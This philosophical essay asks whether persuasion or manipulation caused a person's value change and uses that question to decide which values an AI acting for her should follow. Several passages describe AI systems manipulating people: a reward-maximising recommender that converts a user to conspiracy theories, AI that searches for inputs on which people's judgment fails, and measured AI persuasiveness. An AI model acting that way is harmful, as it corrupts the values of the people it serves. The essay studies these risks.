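# Manipulation versus Rational Persuasion as the Test of Legitimate Value Change

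## The problem of a principal whose values have changed

People's values change over the course of their lives, often under the influence of parents, teachers, friends, preachers, novelists and advertisers. Philosophers have long asked which of these changes a person can call her own. A common answer is that new values are hers if she reached them through good argument, but not if somebody instilled them in her by manipulation. On this view, a value change is legitimate if the way it came about gives no reason to discount the new value, whatever that value is.

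The question now also arises for AI systems that act for people, and the researcher Nora Ammann has named it the value change problem. An assistant that handles someone's money or correspondence for years relies on some idea of what that person cares about. Eventually the person's values will change, and the assistant must follow either the new values or the old ones. If it could tell persuasion from manipulation, it might have a principled way to choose.

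### Principals, values and beliefs

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how its model Claude should behave, Askell and Carlsmith use the word "principals" for those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. The model should also care about the interests of third parties, but it need not follow their instructions. A principal can be a company, but changed values become a problem when the principal is a human being, because the AI should serve her values as well as her instructions.

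A value change is a lasting change in what a person cares about for its own sake, as distinct from a change in factual belief. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes someone deciding whether to support a development project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might lead this person to believe that the land is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. Better information would correct that belief. But the person might instead understand the forest accurately and, under pressure they do not notice, come to hold that economic needs should override environmental protection. There may be no fact about the forest that would reverse this change. The two kinds of change often happen together, since people tend to start caring about a thing by learning about it.

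Passing moods and lapses of attention are not value changes either, though they can look the same from outside. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the pair involved many trade-offs. Some participants had begun to weigh fewer factors, while others' answers seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues think an AI should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue, but they point out that methods which learn only from people's choices are poor at identifying how and why a preference changed. Two weeks of hypothetical choices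 are little evidence of how often people's deeper values shift, but they do show how much noise an AI would have to filter out.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Philosophers usually divide influence into coercion, rational persuasion and manipulation. In *Manipulation*, Todd (2013) illustrates the first two with two people who want Valerie's money. Cody demands her money or her life. He is attempting coercion, which is influence by force or by threats that leave no acceptable alternative. Rick, a charity worker, points out the moral reasons she has to help people in need. He is attempting rational persuasion, which works by offering reasons that the person can examine and reject. Manipulation is influence that is neither of these and is open to objection because of how it works.

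*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) illustrates manipulation with the example of Irving, who has failed to give Tonya convincing reasons to do as he wishes. He might exaggerate the advantages, make her feel guilty, nag, tell her that her friends will reject her, make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his, or let her know that he will sulk and withdraw his friendship. Most of these tactics have everyday names, such as guilt trip, peer pressure, gaslighting and emotional blackmail. Manipulation is hard to define because the tactics have little in common apart from being examples of it.

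The words "open to objection" matter in the definition because much harmless influence also falls between argument and force. Todd mentions a man who wears cologne on a date. He hopes to attract his date, but not by having his date reflect on the cologne and find it a good reason. Few people would call him a manipulator. If manipulation included everything outside argument and force, and were always wrong, rational persuasion would be the only decent way to influence anybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this conclusion radical.

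The encyclopedia distinguishes two questions about manipulation. The identification question is which influences are manipulative. Philosophers have answered it by pointing to influence that bypasses reason, stays hidden, tricks or pressures the person, or comes from a certain attitude in the influencer. The evaluation question is when and why manipulation is wrong. It need not always be wrong. Suppose Tonya, a terrorist, has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving, her interrogator, manipulates her into revealing where it is. Most people would say that he does right, all things considered.

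An AI whose principal's values have changed has to go beyond both questions. The evaluation question concerns the influencer's conduct, but the AI needs to know how much weight the resulting value deserves, and judging the conduct doesn't always settle that. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to return, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. One may regret his method and still think that anyone who acts for Tonya should respect her resolve, which was hers before he interfered.

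The philosophical literature also differs from the AI's problem in the size of the change it considers. Most of the stock examples of manipulation concern a single choice, such as whether to take a drug, buy a phone or smoke a cigarette. Writers on free will use the same word for something far more drastic, the wholesale reprogramming of a mind by brain implants or brainwashing, which the encyclopedia calls global manipulation. A lasting change in one or two of a person's values lies between these, and an account that works well for either may not work for it.

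Writers on AI have not agreed on how to separate manipulation from rational persuasion. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describe manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. They describe rational persuasion as influence by honest and rational arguments, such that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. They call the distinction "contentious" in practice because researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and separate it from legitimate influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) instead defines manipulation as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. The first definition of manipulation has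 trouble with emotional blackmail, because the victim is usually aware of it, and the second has trouble with software that nobody designed to subvert anything.

### Two uses of the distinction

Work on AI uses the distinction between persuasion and manipulation in two ways, one of which is to limit what an AI may do to people. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to change people's beliefs and actions only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant, and never by means that "bypass their rational agency". *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support human agency, deducts five points if an assistant directly pressures a user to change or abandon a stated value, and three points if it steers the user away from the value by subtler tactics.

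The other, harder use of the test is to decide whether a person's already changed values should guide the AI. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard this and order fast food. If the assistant had soothed her worries about health because a contented Alice is easier to satisfy, she might sincerely endorse the result, even though her earlier self would have found it horrifying. The problem is to decide which of Alice's preferences has authority.

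A rule that works well for an AI's own conduct can fail as a test of whether someone else's values changed legitimately. *HumanAgencyBench* lists unsolicited counterarguments among the subtle tactics for which an assistant loses points. That is a defensible restriction on a machine that talks to millions of people, but it would be absurd as a test of value change, because it would discredit everyone who ever changed their mind after hearing an argument they hadn't asked for. Mistakes also matter more when judging a principal's values. An AI that holds back a doubtful argument loses little, but one that wrongly dismisses its principal's new values overrides her, and one that wrongly accepts them may end up working for whoever manipulated her. The AI also has a record of its own words, but it usually doesn't know how her values changed.

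*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that designers model preference change explicitly and limit an AI's influence according to people's "meta-preferences", roughly their preferences about their own preferences. The aim is to make the mechanisms of change visible and governable while leaving people free to change. But someone must still decide which mechanisms are acceptable.

### Ana and the five routes

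Ana runs a charitable fund that has paid for anti-poverty work in her city for years, and an AI manages its grants. She tells the AI to move the money to a new cause because she now cares about it more. Her beliefs about the old programmes have not changed. The example leaves the new cause unnamed so that readers' verdicts don't depend on whether they like it. Ana's values changed by one of five routes.

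- A friend argued with her over several months. She raised objections, and he answered some of them and granted others.
- She saw a harrowing documentary and could not put it out of her mind.
- She joined a group whose members flattered her, cut her off from her old friends and pressed her to prove her commitment.
- She talked to a chatbot that told her only true things, all of them on one side of the question.
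- She watched a video feed that selects whatever keeps people watching longest. Nobody intended her to take up the cause.

Ana gives the same instruction in all five cases, and if the AI asks, she will sincerely say that the new value is her own.

Most people would accept the change that the friend brought about and distrust the one that came from the group. The other routes are less clear. The documentary resembles graphic warnings about smoking, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as "not obviously manipulative" even when they contain no new information. The chatbot is open to doubt because, according to the same entry, merely selecting which accurate information to present might be manipulative. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the question that applies to the video feed, which is how to evaluate influence that can't be traced to an identifiable human intention.

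Carroll and colleagues explain how such a feed could change someone's values without anyone intending it. In their toy model, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob initially hates the idea and rates the first exposure minus 100, but that exposure converts him, and he rates each later one plus 100. A system that maximises the sum of these ratings, each based on Bob's values at the time, will therefore convert him if it has more than two steps. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time pursue roughly this objective. The model establishes that the incentive exists, but how often real feeds act on it is an empirical question.

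### What a usable line would have to do

Ana's AI could use a line between legitimate and illegitimate value change only if the line met four requirements.

The test must not presuppose which values are right. An AI that approved of changes towards good values and called the rest manipulation would be putting its own values in place of Ana's. This is easy to do by accident. Carroll and colleagues found that they could keep the mathematics of Bob's case, tell a different story about it, and make the same influence look desirable. People who object to Bob's conversion may therefore be objecting to conspiracy theories rather than to the influence itself. Staying with the old values is not neutral either. In another of their examples, a therapy chatbot learns Charlie's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and goes on encouraging those patterns although he might have come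 to question them. If Ana's AI always kept the money in local poverty work, it would be treating her earlier values as the correct ones.

The test must also get the clear cases right by accepting the change that the friend's arguments produced and rejecting the one that the group produced. A test that accepts every change, or none, is no help. Formal proposals tend towards one of these failures. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to define what an AI should optimise when preferences change, and found that each either risked undesirable influence or was so cautious that in many settings the best action was to do nothing.

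The line must be drawn using evidence that an AI could have. Ana's assistant may see her messages and calendar, but it will not have heard her friend make his case, and it may never learn what the group said to her. Sharma and colleagues faced a similar problem when they analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude. To protect privacy, they had to judge each conversation on its own, and they mostly rated its potential to distort a person's values, because a transcript often does not show what the person valued or later did. Ana's satisfaction would not be enough to show that the change was legitimate either. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average.

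Finally, the line must hold against a persuader far more skilled than the person. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* argues that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's rational scrutiny. That protects Ana from her friend, whose arguments she can take apart, but it protects her less from a persuader who can foresee every objection she will raise. Bengio and colleagues report an experiment with trivia questions in which AI systems shifted people's beliefs about the right answer by 17 percentage points and other humans shifted them by 9. They also cite an estimate that every tenfold increase in the computing power used for training adds about 1.8 points of persuasiveness. These studies measured beliefs and opinions, mostly in laboratories, and there is little evidence from the wider world. Still, a line that relied on people seeing through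 bad arguments would protect them less as persuaders became more skilled.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written on AI safety, has argued that the danger remains even when an AI means well. Learned models can be fooled by adversarial examples, which are inputs that exploit a model's quirks to produce a confident wrong answer, and they become unreliable in situations unlike those they learned from. Wei Dai sees no reason to expect human values to lack these faults. A well-meaning AI might give people new powers faster than their moral development could keep up, or offer them options that some part of their motivation cannot resist. While trying to find out what people most want, it might in effect search for the inputs on which their judgment fails. It might also, at their request, produce moral arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong. If such an argument changed Ana's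 values, the process would look like the one her friend went through, but the change would be a corruption even though no one had manipulated her.

One objection is that people, unlike image classifiers, can reason explicitly and notice that something is wrong. Wei Dai agrees that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but replies that both can err in the same direction, as in wishful thinking, and that the check would probably fail against a much stronger optimiser. A deeper objection is that if a person's values are themselves the standard, it is not obvious what they could be wrong about. A classifier that calls a turtle a rifle, by contrast, is wrong because the object is a turtle. Anyone who speaks of corrupted values needs to answer this objection, and the requirement of neutrality prevents them from simply saying that the new values are bad.

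When someone does intend to manipulate, Wei Dai expects the attacker to have the advantage. An AI can learn to manipulate by checking whether the target has adopted the desired values, which is easy to measure. A defending AI has no comparable measure, because it is unclear how to tell manipulation from useful information or discussion. The defending AI could shut out all outside contact, but then Ana would lose her friend's arguments along with the group's flattery, and her moral development would suffer.

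## Rational persuasion, and whether argument can change values

If Ana's AI accepted only new values that came from good argument, it would need to know what good argument involves. It would also need an answer to philosophers who hold that argument can change people's beliefs but ultimately never their values.

### The conditions of rational persuasion

A persuader must offer reasons that bear on the question, be open about what he is trying to achieve, and leave the other person room to refuse. Ana's friend met these conditions. Ana knew what he wanted her to conclude, and she could have gone on funding anti-poverty work without losing his friendship. The group gave her much less room, because its members had cut her off from the people who might have helped her refuse.

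Persuasion of this kind can work at different levels. In *Manipulation in Politics*, the philosopher Robert Noggle (2021) points out that facts can show people how best to get what they already prefer, or lead them to revise a preference that serves their deepest values badly. People can also reflect rationally on those deepest values. Noggle thinks that all three preserve a person's autonomy and may even increase it. But only reflection on the deepest values clearly changes what someone cares about for its own sake, and it is the hardest to explain.

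The political scientist Keith Dowding adds conditions on the persuader's state of mind. In *Power and Persuasion* (2015), he requires a persuader to use only the reasons that convinced him, so that a listener who is persuaded will hold the view on roughly the same grounds. The persuader must also want to find the truth together with the listener, or to reach a real agreement, and so must be willing to change his own mind. Dowding later extended the idea to emotions: a persuader may stir only those he really has, and both people must feel them for the same reason. Noggle gives the example of a politician who fears immigration because immigrants may become citizens and vote for the other party. If he makes voters fear immigration by talking about crime, he breaks the condition, because their reason for fearing it differs from his.

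Dowding accepts that persuasion may never fully meet his first two conditions, and he uses them to judge how manipulative an exchange is. Trust poses a difficulty, because a patient who takes her doctor's word doesn't share the doctor's grounds, yet the doctor has not manipulated her. Dowding argues that testimony, authority and trust do not defeat his account.

A harder problem arises when the two people have different values. Suppose an atheist tells a Christian friend that the parable of the Good Samaritan obliges her to help refugees. The parable is not his own reason for helping them, though he may sincerely think it gives her one. If Dowding's rule forbids this, nobody may reason with another person from that person's own starting point, which is the most obvious way to reason about values. A looser reading requires only that both think the parable supports the conclusion for someone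 of her faith. But that reading also allows a persuader to search her commitments for whichever one will lead her to the conclusion he wants.

Noggle raises a different problem. Dozens of people may work on one campaign advertisement, so it is unclear whose reasons and feelings the audience would have to share. The same is true of the documentary that moved Ana. The problem is worse for her video feed, because the software that selects the videos has no reasons or feelings to share. Dowding's conditions suit a conversation between two people, such as Ana's months of argument with her friend, better than they suit the other routes.

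### The case against arguing about values

Even a persuader who met every condition might be unable to change anyone's values. The sceptical argument runs as follows.

1. Reason by itself settles only what the facts are and which means will achieve an end.
2. Two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about what matters.
3. When they do, only non-rational influence can bring them to agree.
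4. So nobody can change another person's ultimate values by rational persuasion, and where those values are concerned there is no line between persuasion and manipulation.

The first premise comes from David Hume, who argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that a passion does not represent the world as being any particular way, so it cannot be true or false, and reason cannot contradict it. Reason can correct a passion only when the passion rests on a false belief, or when the person has chosen means that won't work. He concluded that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than get a scratch on his finger is not, strictly speaking, unreasonable.

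The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson supplied the next two premises, chiefly in *Ethics and Language* (1944). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* describes how he distinguished disagreement in belief, where two beliefs cannot both be true, from disagreement in attitude, where two people's wants cannot both be satisfied. For example, John and his mother agree that football is dangerous but disagree in attitude, because he wants to play anyway and she doesn't want him to. Most moral disputes involve both kinds of disagreement. A union and a company arguing over wages may disagree about the cost of living and the company's earnings as well as about what they want. Stevenson thought the ethical issue would remain if they agreed on all those facts but still had divergent aims, and would end if they came to want the same thing, even with some of the facts still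 in doubt.

Stevenson then sorted the ways people use language to change each other's attitudes. He called a method "rational" if it works by giving reasons, which change attitudes by changing beliefs. He called all other methods "persuasion", including metaphor, tone of voice, repetition and the emotional force of words. His "persuasion" is therefore close to the opposite of what other writers mean by rational persuasion. One of his examples is the persuasive definition, which gives a familiar word a new meaning while keeping its emotional charge. Suppose someone looks down on a friend who has had little schooling and speaks ungrammatically, and says that he lacks culture. Another person replies that culture in the true sense means imaginative sensitivity and originality, which the friend has in abundance. The second speaker offers no new fact about the friend, but tries to win admiration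 for him by changing what "culture" means.

In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre argued that the sceptical conclusion follows from emotivism, the doctrine that moral judgements only express preferences, attitudes or feelings. If emotivism were true, people could use moral language only to express their own attitudes and influence those of others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* reports that he thought emotivism leaves no real difference between manipulating people and dealing with them in other ways. MacIntyre rejected emotivism because he thought people could work out rationally what the best life for human beings is. But he believed that modern people no longer agree about that life, so they have no shared standard for moral argument and behave as if emotivism were true.

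The philosopher G. E. Moore and his admirers illustrate MacIntyre's point. Moore held that goodness is a property that people recognise by a kind of intuition. As Mahon (2013) explains in *MacIntyre and the Emotivists*, this view implies that people who seem to disagree about what is good must really disagree about the ordinary facts, and will have the same intuition once they fully appreciate those facts. But the economist John Maynard Keynes, who belonged to the circle, remembered that victory went to those with "the greatest appearance of clear, undoubting conviction". He described Moore gasping in disbelief and shaking his head, Lytton Strachey falling grimly silent, and Lowes Dickinson shrugging. They believed that they were helping each other to see the truth, but on MacIntyre's reading they were expressing preferences and pressing them on one another.

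### What arguments can do to a value

Hume's premise leaves more room for argument than the sceptic allows. Many values rest partly on beliefs, and an argument that removes the belief can remove the value. A man who despises a group of people because he thinks them dishonest may stop when he learns that they are not. Argument can also show what a value implies. Stevenson describes someone who disapproves of policies that burden the poor while making little difference to the rich, but who praises one such policy without realising what it does. When she finds out, her own values give her a reason to turn against it. Hume allowed for something similar in his later *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), where he wrote that we must often reason a good deal before our moral feelings are directed at their proper object, and that argument can correct a false taste in the fine arts.

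Argument can also expose inconsistency. Ana may have said that she funds anti-poverty work because nobody should suffer through bad luck. Her friend could point out that this reason applies equally to the people the new cause would help. Once she sees this, she cannot comfortably keep both the principle and her indifference, but something other than logic settles which one she gives up. She might extend her concern to the new people, or she might decide that she cares only about bad luck in her own city.

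Argument could change a person's ultimate values as well as derived ones, because few people's values form a neat hierarchy in which a handful support all the rest. Ana may care about her city, about fairness and about relieving pain without any of these depending on the others. When they conflict, she may adjust any of them, and after enough adjustments she could care about different things for their own sake, without argument having given way to something else at any point. A sceptic will say that all these arguments change only derived values, which is true of people whose values do form such a hierarchy.

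The premise about lasting disagreement is plausible. MacIntyre's examples include the dispute over abortion in the United States, where each side reasons validly from premises that the other rejects. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the percentages for and against legal abortion have hardly moved since 1973. But the percentages could stay steady while many people changed their minds in both directions. More importantly, the premise concerns whether argument can bring two people to agree, whereas Ana's AI has to determine whether argument changed one person. An argument that would not persuade every reasonable listener may still give Ana an excellent reason, because it starts from things she cares about and others don't.

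Bernard Williams argued in "Internal and External Reasons" (1979) that a person has a reason to do something only if she could reach the decision to do it by sound deliberation from her existing motivations. These motivations include desires, loyalties, projects, emotional habits and dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways. Williams also understood deliberation broadly. It includes correcting errors, as when a man who wants a gin and tonic learns that the bottle holds petrol. It also includes weighing one aim against another, working out what would count as achieving a vague aim such as an entertaining evening, and imagining what an option would be like. Imagination can create new desires and destroy old ones, so a person who deliberates well may end up with different motivations from those she began with.

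Williams applied his account to Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story whose family insists that he join the army, although he has no motivation to do so. Williams denied that Owen has a reason to enlist. Owen's father might speak so movingly that Owen came to want a military career and to believe he had a reason for one, but that would not show that Owen had considered the matter correctly. By the same reasoning, a thoroughly callous man may have no reason to be kind. Others can call him cruel, but they cannot show that he is irrational. Many philosophers dislike this result, and those who believe that some moral reasons hold for everyone reject it.

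On Williams's account, a change like Ana's can be judged by whether she could have reached the new value by sound deliberation from what she cared about before. This standard is promising but imprecise. Williams thought it essentially vague where deliberation ends, since imagination has no fixed limits. A clever persuader could also construct a respectable-looking route from almost anyone's concerns to a wide range of new ones.

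The step from the third premise to the conclusion is the weakest part of the sceptical argument, because it treats all non-rational influence as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes Martin Luther King's repetition of "I have a dream" among its examples of Stevenson's non-rational "persuasion", but few people would say that King manipulated the crowd. Some of Stevenson's "rational" methods, meanwhile, are plainly objectionable. He defined a reason as any factual statement that a speaker thinks is likely to alter attitudes. His colleague Richard Brandt objected that, on this definition, a man who opposes socialised medicine because supporting it would get him thrown out of his favourite club has as relevant a reason as any other. Ana's group could truthfully tell her that they will drop her if she hesitates, and Stevenson would have to classify the remark as a reason.

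Stevenson replied that he was only describing how people influence each other. Calling a reason relevant means saying that it ought to make a difference, which is a further moral judgement that he was as free to make as anyone. The reply also gives emotivists an answer to MacIntyre. They can sincerely condemn flattery and threats and approve of patient argument. They also need not treat each other merely as instruments, since Stevenson held that a disagreement in attitude can be an exchange in which both people's aims change and both benefit. But emotivists cannot claim that the distinction between good and bad influence is a fact independent of anyone's attitudes. An AI that applied the distinction would be relying on somebody's values about how people should treat each other, though it could remain neutral about the values that people reach as a result.

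### Feelings that register reasons

The sceptical argument also assumes that feeling and reason are separate, so that whatever works through feeling must bypass reason. The philosopher Jamie Dow rejects this assumption in *The Persuasive Use of Emotions* (2019). He argues that persuaders should convince people on grounds that help to justify the conclusion, but need not be dispassionate. His main example is Sojourner Truth's speech at a women's convention in Akron, Ohio, in 1851. Truth said that she had ploughed, reaped and chopped, and could do as much work as any man. She asked why, if a man had a quart of intellect and a woman only a pint, the woman shouldn't have her little pint full. She roused admiration for women's work, indignation at their treatment and amusement at her opponents. Dow thinks it would be absurd to say that she should have left out these emotional appeals. He adds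 that a ban on emotional speech would give still more weight to white, middle-class men and less to people who speak in a more heated style.

Dow draws on Aristotle's *Rhetoric* to explain how such a speech can justify a conclusion. Aristotle told speakers who wanted to make an audience angry to show that their opponent had done the kind of thing that deserves anger. On Dow's reading, those facts work like premises, the anger is an interim conclusion, and the audience reasons from it to a verdict. This is legitimate only if the emotion presents the world as being a certain way, the person accepts that the world is that way, and the emotion can be justified or unjustified, much as a belief can. Justified indignation can then pass its justification on to the belief that women should have the vote.

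Some critics accuse theorists of deliberative democracy of excluding emotion. Neblo (2020) answers them by quoting Jürgen Habermas, a leading figure in that tradition, who held that resentment points to standards that go beyond the individual. Someone who resents an insult is hurt, but she also believes she has suffered a wrong that others should recognise.

One objection is that people often keep feeling an emotion after rejecting the judgment it seems to involve. Someone may be terrified of flying even though she knows it is safe, so her fear can hardly involve accepting that she is in danger. Dow could treat such fear as a malfunction, like an optical illusion that persists after one has measured the lines. A deeper objection concerns values. Dow discusses persuasion that aims at belief, and indignation is justified only if the treatment that provokes it really is unjust. Truth's speech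 showed listeners who already cared about fairness that excluding women violated it, so their indignation responded to a reason they already had. If a listener had no such concern, his indignation would have been the beginning of a new value, and nothing in his earlier outlook would have shown that it was fitting.

Treating some feelings as rational makes the account of persuasion more believable. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule asks people to imagine being on the receiving end of what they plan to do. This may work more through feeling than through fact, but it is an ordinary part of moral discussion. However, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, anyone who accepts this account must then say which emotional appeals are manipulative, and that is close to the question that the contrast between reason and manipulation was supposed to answer.

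### Values that people grow into

Argument plays little part in some of the changes in values that people welcome most. MacIntyre describes an adult who teaches an uninterested child to play chess by offering candy for playing and more candy for winning. At first the child has every reason to cheat. With time she may come to enjoy the skills the game demands, and then cheating would deprive her of what she wants. She would have come to value chess through candy and practice rather than argument, accepting the rules and the judgement of better players because she could not yet judge for herself. Yet it would be odd to tell her as an adult that her love of chess is not her own.

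L. A. Paul examines much larger changes in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without having it, and personally transformative if it changes her core preferences. Becoming a parent is often both. Paul argues that this is a problem for the standard theory of rational choice, in which a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. Before having a child, a woman does not know what it will be like, so she cannot assign the outcome a value. The experience will also change the preferences she uses to value things. Some decision theorists reply that she can treat her future preferences as one more uncertain fact and learn about them from other parents. Even if they are right about the decision,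 a mother seldom comes to love her child because of an argument, and an AI that discounted her love for that reason would serve her badly.

Paul also imagines people deciding whether to become vampires. Everyone who has done it says the life is wonderful. But the bite changes what people like, so their enthusiasm may show only that the change is thorough. The same doubt applies to Ana, who would sincerely endorse her new value whichever route led her to it. The parent and the vampire both changed without being argued into it, and both are glad they did, so those facts can't explain why anyone would trust one change more than the other.

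Agnes Callard thinks people often do more to bring about such changes than Paul's picture of a single leap suggests. In *Aspiration* (2018) she discusses a student who takes a music class because she wants to learn to appreciate classical music. The student cannot yet hear most of what makes the music valuable, so she cannot be acting on a full grasp of its value. She is not there just for a good grade either, since she would feel she had failed if that was all she got. Callard says the student acts on a proleptic reason, one that rests on a value she only partly grasps and expects to understand better later. The student knows this reason is inadequate and is working to replace it.

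Callard's account explains how someone can help form her own values without first having an argument for them, but it does not separate good teachers from bad ones. Like the music student, a recruit to Ana's group could say that she doesn't yet understand what she is pursuing but trusts the people who do and is working to become like them. The difference is how those people treat her. A decent music teacher does not punish a student for finding a symphony dull, or tell her to stop seeing friends who prefer jazz.

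Richard Rorty made a similar case about morality in "Human Rights, Rationality, and Sentimentality", a lecture published in 1993. He argued that the spread of concern for human rights owed little to advances in moral knowledge and much to "sad and sentimental stories". One of his examples is *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, the novel that turned many American readers against slavery. Rorty thought philosophers had wasted their effort on the psychopath who cares about nobody, when the more common problem is a person who treats his own family and neighbours well and asks why he should care about a stranger whose habits disgust him. Telling him that kinship is morally irrelevant seldom helps. It works better to tell him what it is like to be far from home among strangers, or that the stranger's mother would grieve for her.

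Williams might say that such stories use imagination to extend sympathies the listener already has, and Dow might say that they arouse feelings for which there are good grounds. Rorty wanted no such defence. He called the work "manipulating sentiments" and recommended more of it. But people who incite hatred also tell sad stories, often true ones, about what the enemy has done to their own side. A reader who approves of *Uncle Tom's Cabin* and condemns the propaganda cannot justify the difference by saying that the novel changed people through argument and the propaganda through feeling. She also cannot appeal to the goodness of the cause if the test is to be neutral between values.

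The requirement that a new value come from good argument is therefore too narrow. It would rule out the changes in the chess player, the parent, the music student and the reader of *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, and it would rule out the influence of Ana's documentary whether or not the film was honest. It may also be too permissive, since a persuader can mislead someone with sound arguments and carefully selected facts. A more workable approach is to accept a value change unless something in its history counts against it, and manipulation is the most obvious thing to look for. That approach needs an account of manipulation that distinguishes the music teacher from the recruiter by something other than how much each of them argued.

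## Influence that bypasses reason

Many philosophers believe that manipulation bypasses or damages a person's reasoning. Gorin (2014) rejects this view in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, but thinks it is the dominant one if any view is. This bypassing account would suit Ana's AI because it concerns what an influence did to her thinking rather than what she came to care about. It also doesn't require an argument for every new value. The child who grew to love chess could think for herself throughout, so the account gives no reason to discount her love of the game.

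But "bypassing" can mean three things. On the strict reading, an influence changes what someone does or wants without engaging her deliberation at all. On the loose reading, she deliberates, but something other than a reason enters her deliberation and affects the outcome. On the impairment reading, the influence works through her deliberation and makes it worse.

### Influence without deliberation

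The usual illustration of the strict reading is an imaginary kind of subliminal advertising. A message to drink Coke flashes past too quickly for anyone to notice, and people buy Coke without considering whether they want it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that real subliminal messages, hypnosis and conditioning are almost certainly much weaker. If they worked as people imagine, they would clearly be manipulation.

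The philosopher Eric Cave added appeals to unconscious motives. He called this "motive manipulation" and distinguished such motives from a person's "concerns", which are her conscious attitudes in favour of something. In an example Gorin adapts from Cave, a man has grudgingly agreed to go to a play with a friend. On the way, he triggers the friend's unconscious compulsion to check the stove, so they turn back and miss the performance. Cave did not claim that all manipulation works this way.

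An example from the philosopher Alfred Mele is closer to Ana's situation because it involves values. Beth is an academic whose dean wants her to work harder. The dean hires psychologists to brainwash her, and they replace the values that held her back with those of a driven scholar. Beth's own thinking played no part in the change. An AI acting for her would have good grounds to discount her new devotion to work, and could do so without deciding whether hard work is good.

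However, hardly anyone's values change in this way. If the strict reading defined manipulation, none of the tactics Irving tries on Tonya would count, because she thinks about what to do in every case. A guilt trip works only if she considers what she owes him, and flattery works only if she takes in the compliment. In Gorin's political example, Jones, a candidate who doubts that God exists, quotes Scripture to win over religious conservatives. His plan would fail if they couldn't reason, because he needs them to infer that he is like them and to treat this as a reason to vote for him.

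Ana also did some thinking on all five routes, even while the group was flattering her, so an AI that used the strict reading would accept all five changes.

### Non-rational influences on deliberation

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described manipulation more broadly. Unlike coercion, he said, it leaves a person's options alone but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". This wording covers changes in values as well as single choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it to introduce the loose reading, on which manipulation puts non-rational influences into someone's deliberation. This reading covers guilt trips and flattery. Suppose Irving compliments Tonya to get her to do what he wants. Her pleasure at the compliments affects her decision, even though it has no bearing on whether she should do it.

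But the loose reading also covers much harmless influence, including the graphic warnings about smoking (an example from the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby), similar warnings about texting while driving, and many appeals to the Golden Rule. It also covers dressing up for a job interview, which is meant to influence the interviewer even though one day's clothes are poor evidence of what the applicant is usually like. A defender of the loose reading could call all these cases manipulation and add that some manipulation is innocent. She would then have to explain what separates innocent manipulation from the rest, which is the problem she started with.

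Non-rational influence is not a reliable sign that a new value is suspect. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, note that being madly in love or deeply angry may give rise to beliefs and emotions without making them suspect. They conclude that anyone who defends an account of manipulation as bypassing reason must explain when a non-rational origin makes a belief or emotion suspect.

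Dow's idea that emotions can be justified offers one explanation. A smoker's fear is justified because smoking is dangerous, while a guilt trip makes someone feel guiltier than her conduct warrants. But it is still hard to say which emotional appeals are manipulative, and harder when they change values. The smoker's fear can be checked against death rates, but there is no such independent standard for Ana's response to the documentary. She was horrified by what she saw and now gives it more weight than poverty in her own city. People who think the new cause matters that much will find her horror fitting, while others will find it excessive, and they cannot settle that disagreement without settling how much the cause matters.

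### Deliberation made worse

Several philosophers now say that manipulation harms deliberation rather than bypassing it. Jason Hanna suggests that manipulation, or at least some types of it, is the intentional use of non-rational means that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse". By this definition, a graphic warning isn't manipulative if it helps smokers take seriously a danger they knew about but ignored. Irving's guilt trip is manipulative if it makes Tonya give his disappointment more weight than it deserves.

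Massimo Renzo develops this idea, arguing that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. The manipulator exploits her ability to make decisions to undermine the decisions she makes. Gorin describes officials who want a law that will strengthen their hold on power and enrich their patrons. They first frighten the public through a compliant press, then present the law as a security measure. The citizens do think about the law, but fear leads them to give too much weight to safety.

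Renzo's remark about wrong reasons is useful for judging new values. Suppose Ana's new cause is excellent, but she took it up because its supporters admired her. Their admiration is not evidence about the cause, so Renzo could object to how they won her over while agreeing that the cause deserves her money. Still, a poor first reason need not discredit a value forever, as with the child who first played chess for candy but later came to value the game itself.

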